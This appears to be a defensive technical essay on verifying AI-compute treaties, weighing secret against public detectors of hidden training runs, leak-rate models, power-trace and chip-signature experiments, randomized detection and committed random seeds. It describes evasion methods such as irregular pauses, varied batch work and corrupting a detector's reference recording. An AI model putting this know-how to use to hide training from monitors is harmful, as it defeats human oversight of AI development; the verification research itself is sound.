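The operator could send permitted jobs instead, such as unusual inference or training runs below the treaty's limit. If one is challenged, the operator only has to explain it. The detector will raise false alarms anyway, so a few odd jobs need not look suspicious. But permitted jobs only show how the detector treats permitted work, and a disguised training run may fall in a part of the feature space that they never reach.

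If an operator can test privately on an identical detector, being flagged has no consequences. At five seconds a recording, 355 tests would take about half an hour, plus the time to prepare each one. A state might not have to steal the detector. If two states monitor each other with equipment they designed together, each owns a copy of the detector used to monitor it. Two states that want secret classifiers would therefore have to build them separately, and each would have to accept a device it knows less about.

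### Airline screening and tax audits

Two secret profiles used by the US government show that the protection secrecy gives depends heavily on what a tester can learn and how difficult the testing is. The US aviation regulator introduced a system called CAPS in 1999 to select airline passengers for closer searches. Chakrabarti and Strauss argued in *Carnival Booth* (2002) that a terrorist group could defeat it without knowing the profile. The group would send its members on ordinary flights, note which of them were selected, and assign the attack to someone who was not.

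Suppose the profile selects half of all people and always treats the same person the same way. In a group of five, the chance that it ignores at least one member is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%, and that member can expect to pass again. If the airport searched a random half of passengers each time, a member who had passed before would still face a 50% chance of a search. This is why Chakrabarti and Strauss considered CAPS less secure than random searches. The group also risks very little by testing CAPS, because a selected passenger who carries nothing illegal loses only a few minutes.

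The IRS, the US tax agency, uses a secret score to help choose which returns to audit. The general method is public. According to an IRS account from the 1980s, the agency uses a statistical technique called a discriminant function to rank returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. The exact standards are secret, and under the statute, reproduced by the research group TRAC, no law requires the agency to disclose them if the Treasury Secretary finds that disclosure would seriously impair tax assessment or collection. In a 2019 memo, an IRS lawyer confirmed that the agency would withhold a return's score in a court case.

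A taxpayer would struggle to work out the score because most people file one return a year, audits are rare and slow, and the agency also selects returns for other reasons. Hearing nothing from the agency therefore reveals very little, and an audit of a dishonest return can be expensive.

| | Airline screening | Tax audit score | Treaty classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of tests** | One per flight | About one a year | Many jobs a day |
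| **When the tester learns the result** | At the airport | Months or years later, if ever | When the verifier asks questions |
| **Cost of being selected with nothing to hide** | A short delay | An audit | An explanation, perhaps an inspection |
| **Cost of being selected with something to hide** | Arrest | Tax and penalties | Exposure of a treaty violation |

An operator can run as many jobs as it likes, so a treaty classifier starts out closer to airline screening than to the tax score. The verifier can make it more like the tax score by asking questions rarely and late, but this gives a forbidden training run more time to finish.

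Secrecy did not guarantee that the tax score worked well. Around 2020 the agency's inspectorate, TIGTA, found that some other ways of choosing returns were more productive, although the division that audits small businesses still chose most of its returns by the score. For example, 1,142 returns showing losses of at least $100,000 led to an average of $53,183 in extra tax, a higher average than seven of that division's ten audit strategies produced. TIGTA could make this comparison because it had inside access, which independent testers of a treaty classifier would also need.

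### Leaks, captured equipment and evidence

A state can obtain confidential documents from the agency that inspects it. In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with nuclear treaties, told its members it had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained highly confidential agency documents. The documents included questions that inspectors planned to ask at upcoming inspections, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (Shafaq News, 2025) reports that the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said the incident dated back several years. Iran called the agency's report "highly objectionable" in content, tone and scope.

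Inspectors can write new questions for each visit, so a list of questions loses its value once they have asked them. But a classifier may stay in service for years, and an operator who obtained it could use it that whole time.

The operator can also study the equipment. Researchers who wanted to test the Secure 1000, a body scanner once used in US airports, bought a government-surplus one on eBay, as UC San Diego reported. They found that the scanner, which had been evaluated in secret, could not resist attackers who studied it and adapted. By then the airports had removed their scanners, but jails and courthouses were using them. Retired treaty detectors could be resold in the same way unless the verifier destroyed them all.

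How much an operator can learn from a detector depends on its design. Rahman and Tajdari's proposal puts the monitoring program and the classifier's parameters on the monitored machine and relies on tamper-resistant hardware to protect them, so an operator who broke into that hardware could learn the whole classifier. If the detector is instead a current probe that only sends its readings to the verifier, opening it would reveal what it measures but not how the classifier scores the readings.

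AI has made captured software much quicker to understand. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported that decomp.dev, a website where volunteers rebuilt the source code of video games from the finished programs, was closing because AI had overtaken them. The site's administrator said that a game of moderate size used to take several active contributors years, but that models such as GPT-6 Astra had sped the work up enormously, with people guiding them and reviewing the code. An operator with a copy of the detector's program could use the same tools to find out which features the detector computes. The administrator was describing games, but a workload classifier is a much smaller program. Koebler also describes AI-made "clean room" copies of games, which are similar to substitute models because their makers never look at the original code.

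A successful detection can also end secrecy, because if the verifier accuses a state of hidden training, other governments will want to know how it can tell. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often hold back intelligence about other states' violations because revealing it would expose their sources and methods. *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, an article in Good Authority, describes the same choice leaders face between giving up some future intelligence to make an accusation credible and protecting it at the risk of not being believed. A verifier that explained an alarm in full would give the operator the classifier's features, its threshold and a scored example of a disguise that failed.

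Carnegie and Carson suggest that a properly equipped international organisation can receive sensitive intelligence and act on it without publishing it. A treaty body could handle classifier alarms this way. It could also use an alarm only to decide where to send inspectors, then base any accusation on what they found. That would keep the classifier secret for longer, but only if the inspectors arrived before the operator could remove the evidence.

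### A model of how long secrecy lasts

A simple model can combine these risks. Suppose a detector catches a share *d*_s of hidden training runs while it is secret and a smaller share *d*_k once the operator knows it. Leaks occur at random at a rate of *λ* a year, and the verifier never replaces the classifier. Over *T* years, the average detection rate is

*d*_k + (*d*_s − *d*_k) × (1 − *e*^(−*λT*)) / (*λT*).

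If a detector has a 90% detection rate while secret and 50% once known, and the leak rate is 0.2 a year, it will stay secret for an average of about 4.3 years of a ten-year treaty. Its average detection rate over the treaty is then 50 + 40 × 0.43, or about 67%. A published detector would do better on this measure if open testing and repair raised its detection rate from 50% to more than 67%.

The leak rate matters a great deal and is easy to underestimate. If 20 people have access to the classifier and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking it, the rate is already about 0.2 a year, before counting break-ins or evidence shown to other governments.

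| Leak rate per year | Average detection over ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 54% |

The verifier may not notice a leak. At a rate of 0.2 leaks per year, there is a 63% chance that the classifier has leaked by the end of year five and an 86% chance by the end of year ten. A verifier that had seen no sign of a leak might still tell its government that the detector caught 90% of hidden runs, when the expected figure was 65% after five years and 55% after ten. If the verifier discovered each leak after three years on average and then installed a completely fresh classifier, secrecy would hold for an average of five years out of every eight, and the long-run detection rate would average 75%. This estimate is optimistic because no replacement would be completely fresh.

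The average also assumes that the operator starts its hidden run at a random time. A patient operator would wait until it had the classifier and then face a detection rate of 50%. Against such an operator, secrecy at this leak rate delays the violation by an average of five years but doesn't make it easier to catch. A five-year delay could still be worth having in a treaty meant to slow AI development.

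The starting figure of 90% may also be too high, because an evader can have a substitute from the first day. If a good substitute gave the evader half the benefit of having the real classifier, detection would be 70% while the classifier was secret, and the ten-year average would drop to 59%. Open testing would then have to raise the published detector's rate by only 9 points instead of 17.

Finally, the model assumes that the operator can use a leaked classifier immediately. If the operator's engineers needed two years to understand a captured device, the average would be 74%. If AI tools cut those two years to a few weeks, the average would fall back to about 67%.

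## How well does a detector work when the operator knows all of it?

A detector can catch most hidden training even when the operator knows everything about it, as long as it measures something the operator can't remove without using much more computation. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a published detector caught 87% of the best-disguised runs within a day, and the disguise nearly doubled the computation the operator needed. In Kimpson's test on a real chip, a signature check caught every hidden episode of training, but he had not designed the disguises to beat it.

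### The limit on every detector

The limit on keyed classifiers, whose detection rate can exceed their false-alarm rate by at most *D*, applies equally to public ones. Statisticians call *D* the total variation distance. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that disguised training produces a reading *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that permitted work does. Then

*D* = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

The distance is 0 when the two kinds of work produce each reading equally often, and 1 when no reading could come from both. The limit holds because a detector amounts to a list of readings to flag. Its detection rate is the sum of *P* over the list, and its false-alarm rate is the sum of *Q*. The gap between the two rates is largest, and equals *D*, when the list contains exactly the readings that training produces more often than the other work does.

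With a distance of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate can't exceed 31%, and it may be much lower. Suppose that readings come in three kinds:

| Reading | Permitted work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 40% |
| Irregular | 30% | 20% |
| Rhythmic | 10% | 40% |

The distance here is 0.3. A verifier that flags every rhythmic reading catches 40% of the training and wrongly flags 10% of the permitted work. Those rates differ by 30 points, the most that this distance allows. To cut false alarms to 1%, the verifier can flag only one in ten rhythmic readings, and then it catches 4% of the training.

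Software that tries to recognise AI-written text faces the same limit. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that a better algorithm can bring a detector closer to the limit, but only a different observation can raise it. A verifier can get a different observation by adding a sensor or watching for longer, but not by keeping the classifier secret.

Secret detection criteria, like a secret key, can't help against near-perfect imitation, and the verifier doesn't need them if a public detector would catch every disguise the evader could feasibly use. Secrecy matters only when a feasible disguise would get past a public detector but is still imperfect enough for a secret one to catch.

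### Longer observation and narrower declarations

Longer observation can help a detector. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that if two sources differ at all, the distance between sets of independent samples from them approaches 1 as the sets grow. The number of samples needed to tell the sources apart grows as 1/*D*², where *D* is the distance for a single sample, so if *D* halves, the verifier must watch about four times as long.

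Suppose a detector flags 31% of windows of disguised training and 1% of permitted windows. If the windows are independent and the verifier raises an alarm after three flags in 20 windows, it catches 97% of disguised runs, with false alarms on 0.1% of permitted runs. With five-minute windows, the 20 windows take less than two hours. But windows from the same run are rarely independent, and a disguise that hides one window well may hide the rest too.

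The range of permitted work also matters. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, considers a university that wants to catch AI-written essays without knowing how each student writes. If the false-alarm rate must stay below *α* for every student, then

detection rate ≤ *α* + *D*_nearest,

where *D*_nearest is the distance between AI text and the writing of the student who most resembles it.

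In a data centre, an evader would imitate whichever permitted job is most like training. If that job is at a distance of 0.05 from training and every permitted job must have a false-alarm rate of 1% or less, the detection rate can't exceed 6%, however different the other jobs are. A treaty can raise this limit by requiring the operator to declare its work in advance, since the evader then has fewer jobs to imitate. This helps less if the operator can declare a job that already resembles training.

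### Why imitation costs something

Training includes work that inference doesn't need, mainly the backward pass. This usually takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, according to the research group Epoch AI, whose measurements supported the ratio. Most layers need two calculations in the backward pass, one for their weights and one to pass the error to the previous layer. About two thirds of the computation in a training step therefore has no counterpart in inference, and an evader has to disguise it because they can't skip it.

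The many chips in a large training run also work in a shared rhythm. Each processes its own part of the data, then all of them exchange results before starting the next step. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in fractions of a second, every few seconds. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) instead describes a brief spike in power during the exchange. This disagreement matters little for a detector based on repetition, because either pattern recurs at every step.

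An evader can break up this rhythm or hide it among other work, but doing so usually slows the run or makes the model learn less, as in the disguised runs that Gargiulo and Kulp timed.

### Why total energy is weak evidence

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the total electricity a machine used is a poor measure of how much computation it did, so a verifier is unlikely to avoid these problems by comparing that total with the declared work. On an NVIDIA A100 chip, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even within one common format, it varied by a factor of two, depending largely on the data.

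The same energy bill can therefore cover very different amounts of work. If honest declared work could cost anywhere from *r*_low to *r*_high per operation, and hidden work costs at least *r*_hidden, the energy total allows hidden work of up to

[(*r*_high − *r*_low) × declared work + uncertainty in idle energy] / *r*_hidden.

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the declared work fills 42% of the machine's capacity, and the two constraints together allow hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The hidden work can exceed the machine's capacity because it may use a faster number format than the declared work.

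This is an upper bound that perhaps no real schedule reaches. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran honest and cheating workloads that used the same total energy, and the cheating ones hid work equal to as much as 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The bound falls to 0.059 only if the verifier can repeat the declared work on matching hardware, observe the chip's clock speed and memory use, narrow down its idle power, and assume the hidden work is of a particular kind. No independent check of the clock speed is ready to use. Hiding the calculation from the operator would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the chip.

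### A public detector for a facility's power meter

The timing of the power swings is much better evidence than their total. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues assume an operator who knows the detector, its parameters, its threshold and the meter's specification. The operator doesn't know the meter's random noise, but this noise is about 10,000 times weaker than the fluctuations of inference at the relevant frequencies, so in practice almost nothing about the detector is secret.

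Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power traces. The training part came from a model that *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) developed to study electricity grid stability. In this model, power drops by about 30% between bursts of computation, much less than the swings *EasyRider* describes. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real measurements.

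A training run's rhythm drifts as chips heat up or the network slows, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The detector uses Viterbi tracking, a method borrowed from sonar, to follow the drift. It cuts each five-minute window into 36 overlapping frames and measures how much each of 23 frequencies stands out in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score,

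*V* = (1/*N*) × [Σ *L*ⱼ − Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|],

where *N* is the number of frames, *L*ⱼ is how much the path's frequency stands out in frame *j*, and *k*ⱼ is that frequency's position among the 23. Jumping between frequencies costs points, so a slowly drifting rhythm scores well and scattered random peaks do not.

With a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker caught at least 96% of undisguised training, even when the rhythm drifted widely. A fixed-frequency test caught 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The tracker needs only a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over half a second or less.

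Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight classes of disguise across 46 settings. The tracker caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of them. The exceptions were two settings with irregular pauses and the most extreme setting that varied the amount of work in each training step. A second way of varying the work, tested separately, hid even more windows.

| Disguise | Hidden from fixed-frequency tests | Hidden from the tracker | Extra chip time |
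|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pauses | 88% of windows | 24% | 159% |
| Drifting rhythm | 71% | At most 3% | 356% |
| Varied work, first form | Up to 88% | 55% | 267% |
| Varied work, second form | Not reported | 73% | 93% |

Varying the work makes the model learn less from the same data, though it doesn't slow the chips. A model updates its weights after each batch of examples, and beyond a certain batch size it learns little more from a larger one. Kimpson and colleagues trained a model with 30 million parameters and counted how much more data the disguised run needed to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error. The less effective disguise needed 267% more data and the more effective one 93% more, so an operator would have no reason to use the first. Retuning the training to suit the more effective disguise reduced the extra data to 81%. Frontier models are thousands of times larger,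 and the extra data needed to disguise their training could be quite different.

A treaty body could rate a published detector by the least extra chip time a fully informed evader needs to keep the detection rate below a chosen level. Experiments can only give an upper limit on this amount, because someone may later find a disguise that uses less chip time, much as a new attack can lower the estimated strength of a cipher.

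### Watching for a whole day

Hiding 73% of windows may not be enough for a training run that lasts weeks. To combine the evidence, Kimpson and colleagues compared each window's score with those of 5,000 windows of permitted work. If a fraction *p* of the permitted windows scored at least as high, the window contributed a factor of

1 / (2√*p*),

and the verifier raised an alarm once the product of these factors passed 1,000. A typical permitted window, with *p* = 0.5, multiplies the total by 0.7. A window that outscores all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35, so two of those at the start would be enough for an alarm. If permitted windows are independent, the rule keeps the false-alarm rate below 0.1% per run, however long the verifier watches.

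Within six hours, this rule caught every run that used the first form of varied work. For the second form, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the rest, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the disguise worked about equally well in every window, so the evidence did not build up on average.

The 87% figure probably overstates how well the detector would work against an operator who knows it. The second disguise works well only at some rhythms, and the simulation chose each run's rhythm at random. An informed operator would try to choose a rhythm that works well, as far as its model and hardware allowed. Kimpson and colleagues also did not combine the disguises or search automatically for better ones.

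Keeping the tracker secret could have some value here. An operator who picked one of the 46 settings at random would probably face a detection rate of at least 95% per window. An operator who had studied the tracker could reduce that rate to 27%. But an operator who guessed that the verifier was looking for a rhythm could simulate a similar tracker and might find the same disguise.

### Where the simulation may be too kind

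Some real training runs have power swings that are too slow for the tracker to detect. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. The tracker only searches for swings that repeat at least once every 3.3 seconds. The verifier could search lower frequencies too, but would have to use longer frames.

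Data-centre owners also have good reasons to smooth out the power swings, which can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that power smoothing completely removed the training pulses across a region-scale cluster. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, partly evening out the power within each step did not fool the tracker, but they did not model equipment that flattens the load entirely. They suggest placing a meter between such equipment and the chips, which would work only if the smoothing happens outside the chips. A treaty that relied on a facility's power meter would probably need rules on smoothing, and grid operators might object to those rules.

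The tracker can also mistake other rhythmic work for training. Kimpson and colleagues built three broader classifiers from the power trace and tested them on five workloads that involved no training, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. All three classifiers flagged each workload at least 97% of the time. A verifier could list the harmless rhythms at each facility and ignore them, but an operator who had the list could give its training run one of those rhythms. The list might therefore need to stay secret even if the tracker is public.

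### Checking a chip against its declared work

Kimpson tested the signature check on a single NVIDIA H200 running a model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was idling, prefill and decode (the phase in which the model writes its answer). He used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each window from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate and get higher scores.

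The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows in each of five classes of disguise. Kimpson also ran it continuously for a day on recordings that contained 188 hidden episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. It caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. That is too little inference to rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour while the chip is serving users.

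None of the disguises was adapted to the check, and the margin was thin. The lowest-scoring window of the hardest disguise scored 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. An evader who had the forest could calculate this score in advance and would need to lower it by only about 0.03. Nobody has measured how much extra computation that would take or tested whether it is possible for a whole run. A few windows of declared work scored higher than 0.658, so the verifier couldn't raise the threshold enough to clear them without missing some training.

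An alarm from this check means only that the chip did something undeclared. The check flagged ordinary scientific computing almost all the time, and also flagged a run that did all the work of training but discarded every update. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

### Integrity matters more than secrecy for the reference

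The operator will know what the reference contains anyway, so the more serious danger is that the operator secretly trains a model during the recording. Kimpson tested this by adding training windows to each part of the reference.

The part of the data that sets the threshold contained 340 windows of declared work, and 5% of them, or 17, scored above the threshold. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training, which filled the top 5% and raised the threshold to their own level. Detection of the hardest disguise fell from 100% to zero. The check also flagged declared work less often, so to the verifier it would have seemed to be working better.

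The other part trains the forest to recognize declared work. When Kimpson added 50 windows of model training to its 680 windows, the forest treated that kind of training as normal. It then flagged none of the windows from a separate, undisguised run that trained all of a model's weights.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson left idling out of the forest's examples but kept it in the recordings that set the threshold, the check missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. When he left idling out of both, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. The second failure is far less dangerous because the verifier would notice it immediately.

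Verifiers can look for silent failures by running known training on the chip and seeing whether the check flags it. This test exposed the check whose forest lacked idling, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows. It would not have exposed the check with the corrupted threshold, which still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hardest disguise. The test therefore needs to include training that closely resembles the declared work.

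Inspectors also need to make sure the operator runs only declared work while they record the reference. They have to do this more than once, because in Kimpson's tests, references recorded in a single short session flagged 29% of the same declared work when it ran on other days. He compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the difficulty is showing that the template itself is authentic.

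### Would a state pay to evade the detector?

Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding training is expensive, but a cost that would stop a company may not stop a state. Let *V* be the value of the forbidden model to the state, *K* the normal cost of training it, *c* the extra cost of the disguise as a fraction of *K*, *p* the chance of being caught before the run finishes, and *L* the loss from being caught. Cheating is worthwhile if

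(1 − *p*) × *V* > (1 + *c*) × *K* + *p* × *L*.

Suppose the model costs $1 billion to train and is worth $20 billion to the state, and that being caught would cost the state $20 billion. If disguise were free, the state would cheat whenever its chance of being caught was below 47.5%. A disguise that added 93% to the training cost would lower that threshold only to about 45%. If the state were sure of escaping detection, cheating would remain worthwhile until the disguise made training 20 times as expensive.

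The extra computation needed for evasion matters more when the treaty limits the number of chips, because the state can't buy more to make up for it. A run that normally takes 100 days on the monitored chips would take 193 days with the second form of varied work. That gives inspectors and whistleblowers another three months to discover the run, and delays the model even if they don't. The state could instead stop at 100 days, but would then train with only about half as much useful computation. If it could add chips freely, it could nearly double their number and still finish the full run in 100 days.

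## Which secrets still protect a detector whose method is public?

A secret that the verifier draws at random and replaces after each use keeps working even when everything else about the detector is public. The verifier can hide which chips it will measure, when it will measure them and which of several detectors it will use. Learning one past draw doesn't help an operator predict the next. Keeping old recordings gives similar protection, because the verifier can run new detectors on them later, and an operator can't study a detector that nobody has built yet.

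### A game with two detectors

Suppose a verifier has two detectors, A and B, and an evader has two disguises. Detector A always catches the first disguise and always misses the second, while B does the reverse. The verifier can run only one detector in each window.

| Verifier's choice | Detection in one window | Detection over ten windows | After a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, published | 0% | 0% | Nothing left to leak |
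| One detector, kept secret | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A fresh secret draw in each window, with the 50:50 odds published | 50% | 99.9% | A leaked past draw changes nothing |

If the verifier publishes which detector it uses, the evader picks the disguise that beats it. Keeping the choice secret forces the evader to guess, and it is caught half the time. But the verifier uses the same detector in all ten windows, so an evader who guesses correctly or learns the choice from a leak gets through all of them.

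With a fresh draw in each window, either disguise has a 50% chance of failing in each one, so its chance of getting through ten windows is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The draw works like a cryptographic key in that it is random, it is very easy to replace, and learning an old one is useless. Keyed classifiers lack the last two properties because they keep the same key the whole time they are in service.

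A verifier that could run both detectors on every window would catch every disguise without a random draw. This may be practical if both detectors are programs that read the same recording, although the false alarm rate would rise from 5% for each detector to as much as 10% for the two together. A random draw is most useful when the measurements themselves are limited, for example when there are fewer probes than chips.

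### The minimax theorem

The verifier loses nothing by announcing the 50:50 odds, and this is true well beyond the example. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be the chance that detector *i* catches disguise *j*. The verifier uses detector *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the evader uses disguise *j* with probability *q*ⱼ. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that

max over *p* of min over *q* of Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ⱼ*M*ᵢⱼ = min over *q* of max over *p* of Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ⱼ*M*ᵢⱼ.

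On the left, the verifier announces its probabilities and the evader responds with the best disguise. On the right, the evader announces first. The two sides are equal in any zero-sum game (one where one player's gain is the other's loss) with a finite number of choices. The verifier therefore does as well by going first as by going second, as long as it hides the draw itself.

The best odds are not always equal. Suppose the detection rates are:

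| | Disguise 1 | Disguise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector A** | 90% | 20% |
| **Detector B** | 30% | 70% |

A verifier that publishes a single detector should choose B, which catches at least 30% of either disguise. If it uses A with probability *p*, the evader has no reason to prefer one disguise over the other when

90*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 20*p* + 70(1 − *p*).

This gives *p* ≈ 0.36 and a detection rate of about 52% for both disguises. The gain is large because the two detectors have different weaknesses. When Fenaux and colleagues did a similar calculation for image classifiers, the gain was only about a third of a percentage point, because one of the defender's options was nearly always better.

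*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to games with infinitely many possible classifiers and attacks. The order of play still makes no difference in these games, although the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the best result without reaching it.

A treaty is not exactly a zero-sum game, because false alarms hurt both sides and the verifier would rather deter a violation than catch one. Deterrence is another reason to publish the odds of detection, since a risk deters only operators who know about it.

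### When one disguise beats every detector

Randomness adds nothing if a single disguise beats every detector in the mixture. The evader uses that disguise, and the draw no longer matters.

An example from Meunier and colleagues shows both the benefit and the limit. Half the points in a set belong to one class and lie at 0 on a line. The rest belong to a second class and lie at −1 or +1. One classifier assigns only points below −½ to the second class, and the other assigns only points above +½ to it. An attacker who can move each point by up to one unit can make either classifier misclassify every point.

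With a 50:50 draw between the two classifiers, the attacker doesn't know which one will classify a point at 0, so moving it left or right succeeds only half the time. But moving a point from −1 or +1 to 0 fools both classifiers. The draw therefore lowers the error rate under attack from 100% to 75%, entirely because of the points at 0.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a draw between two classifiers helps. They assume an attacker who knows which changes fool which classifier. Let *η*₁ and *η*₂ be the shares of cases in which the attacker can fool each classifier. Let *R* be the share in which the attacker can fool either one, but no single change fools both. The draw helps only if

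*R* > |*η*₁ − *η*₂|.

The attacker's best odds are then 50:50, and the attacker's overall success rate is ½(*η*₁ + *η*₂ − *R*). If the attacker can fool each classifier 60% of the time and *R* is 50%, the random draw cuts the success rate to 35%. If *R* is 10%, the rate falls only to 55%. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that a large *R* is hard to achieve in practice, because a change that fools one classifier tends to fool others.

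Earlier results were more encouraging. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters* that some randomized classifier can outperform any fixed one. Their randomized defence was 55% accurate under a strong attack, compared with 42% for a standard hardened network. Two groups later broke this defence. Dbouk and Shanbhag explain that an attacker could always fool one of its two classifiers, so randomizing was unlikely to help.

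Workload detectors may have the same problem. Low-rank adaptation diluted with inference was the hardest disguise for both Rahman and Tajdari's on-chip counters and Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe to detect, so choosing randomly between those two detectors would probably help little against it. A better addition would be a detector with a different weakness, such as the wall-socket meter that registered extra load the on-chip counters couldn't detect. Detectors that use the same sensor also have the same limit, set by the total variation distance, however the verifier mixes them.

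### Measuring a random sample

The verifier can also keep secret which windows it measures. Suppose it measures a random share *s* of windows and catches disguised training in a measured window with probability *d*. The chance of at least one detection in *n* independent windows is

1 − (1 − *sd*)ⁿ.

If the verifier measures 5% of windows and catches training in half of those, each window has a 2.5% chance of exposing the evader. Over 100 five-second windows, or just over eight minutes, the chance of at least one detection is about 92%. At the same sampling rate, even a detector that caught 6% of disguised windows would have a 95% chance of catching at least one over 1,000 windows, or about 83 minutes.

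These figures depend on the operator not knowing the schedule. An operator who knew it could run permitted work in the measured windows and train in all the others. The chance of detection would then be zero, and the operator would lose only 5% of its training time.

Sampling reduces the work of running the detector but doesn't make it more accurate. It reduces detections and false alarms by the same factor, so a single flag is still weak evidence. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a verifier that measured 5% of a day's 17,280 windows would still wrongly flag about nine windows per chip. It would need several flags, or a closer inspection, before accusing anyone.

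The verifier can sample chips in the same way. If it measures a random 5% of chips, it has a 34% chance of measuring at least one chip in an eight-chip training run and a 99.4% chance for a 100-chip run. Random sampling is therefore much more likely to find large runs, which matter most for a treaty, than small ones.

### Correlated windows and visible measurements

The 92% figure assumes that a disguise's success in one window is independent of its success in the next. If instead half of all disguised runs evade the detector in every window and the other half never do, the average detection rate per measured window is still 50%, but the chance of catching a run over 100 windows drops to just under 50%. Watching for longer barely raises it. Some of Kimpson and colleagues' simulated runs behaved like this, which is why their detector levelled off at about 87% after a day.

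Drawing a new detector for each window avoids part of this problem. In the two-detector game, the windows are independent whatever the evader does, because the verifier draws each detector independently. In the sampling calculation, the verifier's draws guarantee independence for the 5% but not for the 50%. A verifier that can't be sure its windows are independent should therefore vary the detector as well as the schedule, provided its detectors have different weaknesses.

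Keeping the measurement schedule secret also fails if the operator can see a measurement begin. An inspector who carries a probe to a rack gives the operator time to switch to permitted work. Reacting during a run is feasible, since one of Rahman and Tajdari's white-box evaders adjusted its work in response to the score from its own copy of the classifier. If the operator takes one second to react, the verifier gets only one second of useful data.

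Permanent sensors that record all the time solve this, because the verifier can choose later which recordings to analyse. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes this approach for the network traffic entering and leaving AI servers. Devices on the cables compute hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, for all the traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the matching data, which is checked in a secure environment inside the facility. The operator can't substitute harmless data, because finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible.

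The verifier makes its random draw only after the operator has decided whether to cheat, so the result can't leak before that decision. A comment on the forum version of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* compares a similar arrangement to a panopticon, because the operator can't predict which link the verifier will sample or when.

Cankaya argues that random checks suit treaties because a state that cheats usually wants to stay hidden, so one detection is enough to expose it, whereas an openly hostile attacker can fail many times. But he notes that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a software mistake. If a state can plausibly blame a malfunction, the risk of a single detection deters it much less. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate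 an anomaly.

### Committing to a random seed

An operator may suspect that the verifier's choices aren't random, and that it is using the audit to look at chips that interest its intelligence services. The verifier can let the operator check the draw afterwards without revealing it beforehand:

1. The verifier picks a random seed *r* and gives the operator its hash, *H*(*r*).
2. The operator replies with a random number of its own, *t*.
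3. The verifier feeds *r* and *t* into a public program, which turns them into a list of chips and windows to measure.
4. After the measurements, the verifier reveals *r*. The operator checks that it matches the hash, then runs the program to confirm that the verifier followed the list.

The hash stops the verifier from changing its seed *r* later. The verifier also can't try many seeds and keep one that selects the chips it wants, because it has to fix *r* before seeing the operator's number *t*. The operator can't predict the list of selected chips because it doesn't know *r* until the audit is over.

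The seed has to be long. An operator could hash all of the roughly one million 20-bit seeds in about a second and find the one that matched, but searching all 256-bit seeds is infeasible. The verifier also needs a new seed for each audit. A single seed used throughout a ten-year treaty would gradually lose its secrecy, as a secret classifier would, and one leak would expose every remaining measurement.

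The treaty should also specify what happens if the verifier refuses to reveal a seed. Otherwise, the verifier could depart from the list and hide it by withholding the seed. The check proves only that the verifier measured the right chips at the right times, not that it interpreted the readings correctly.

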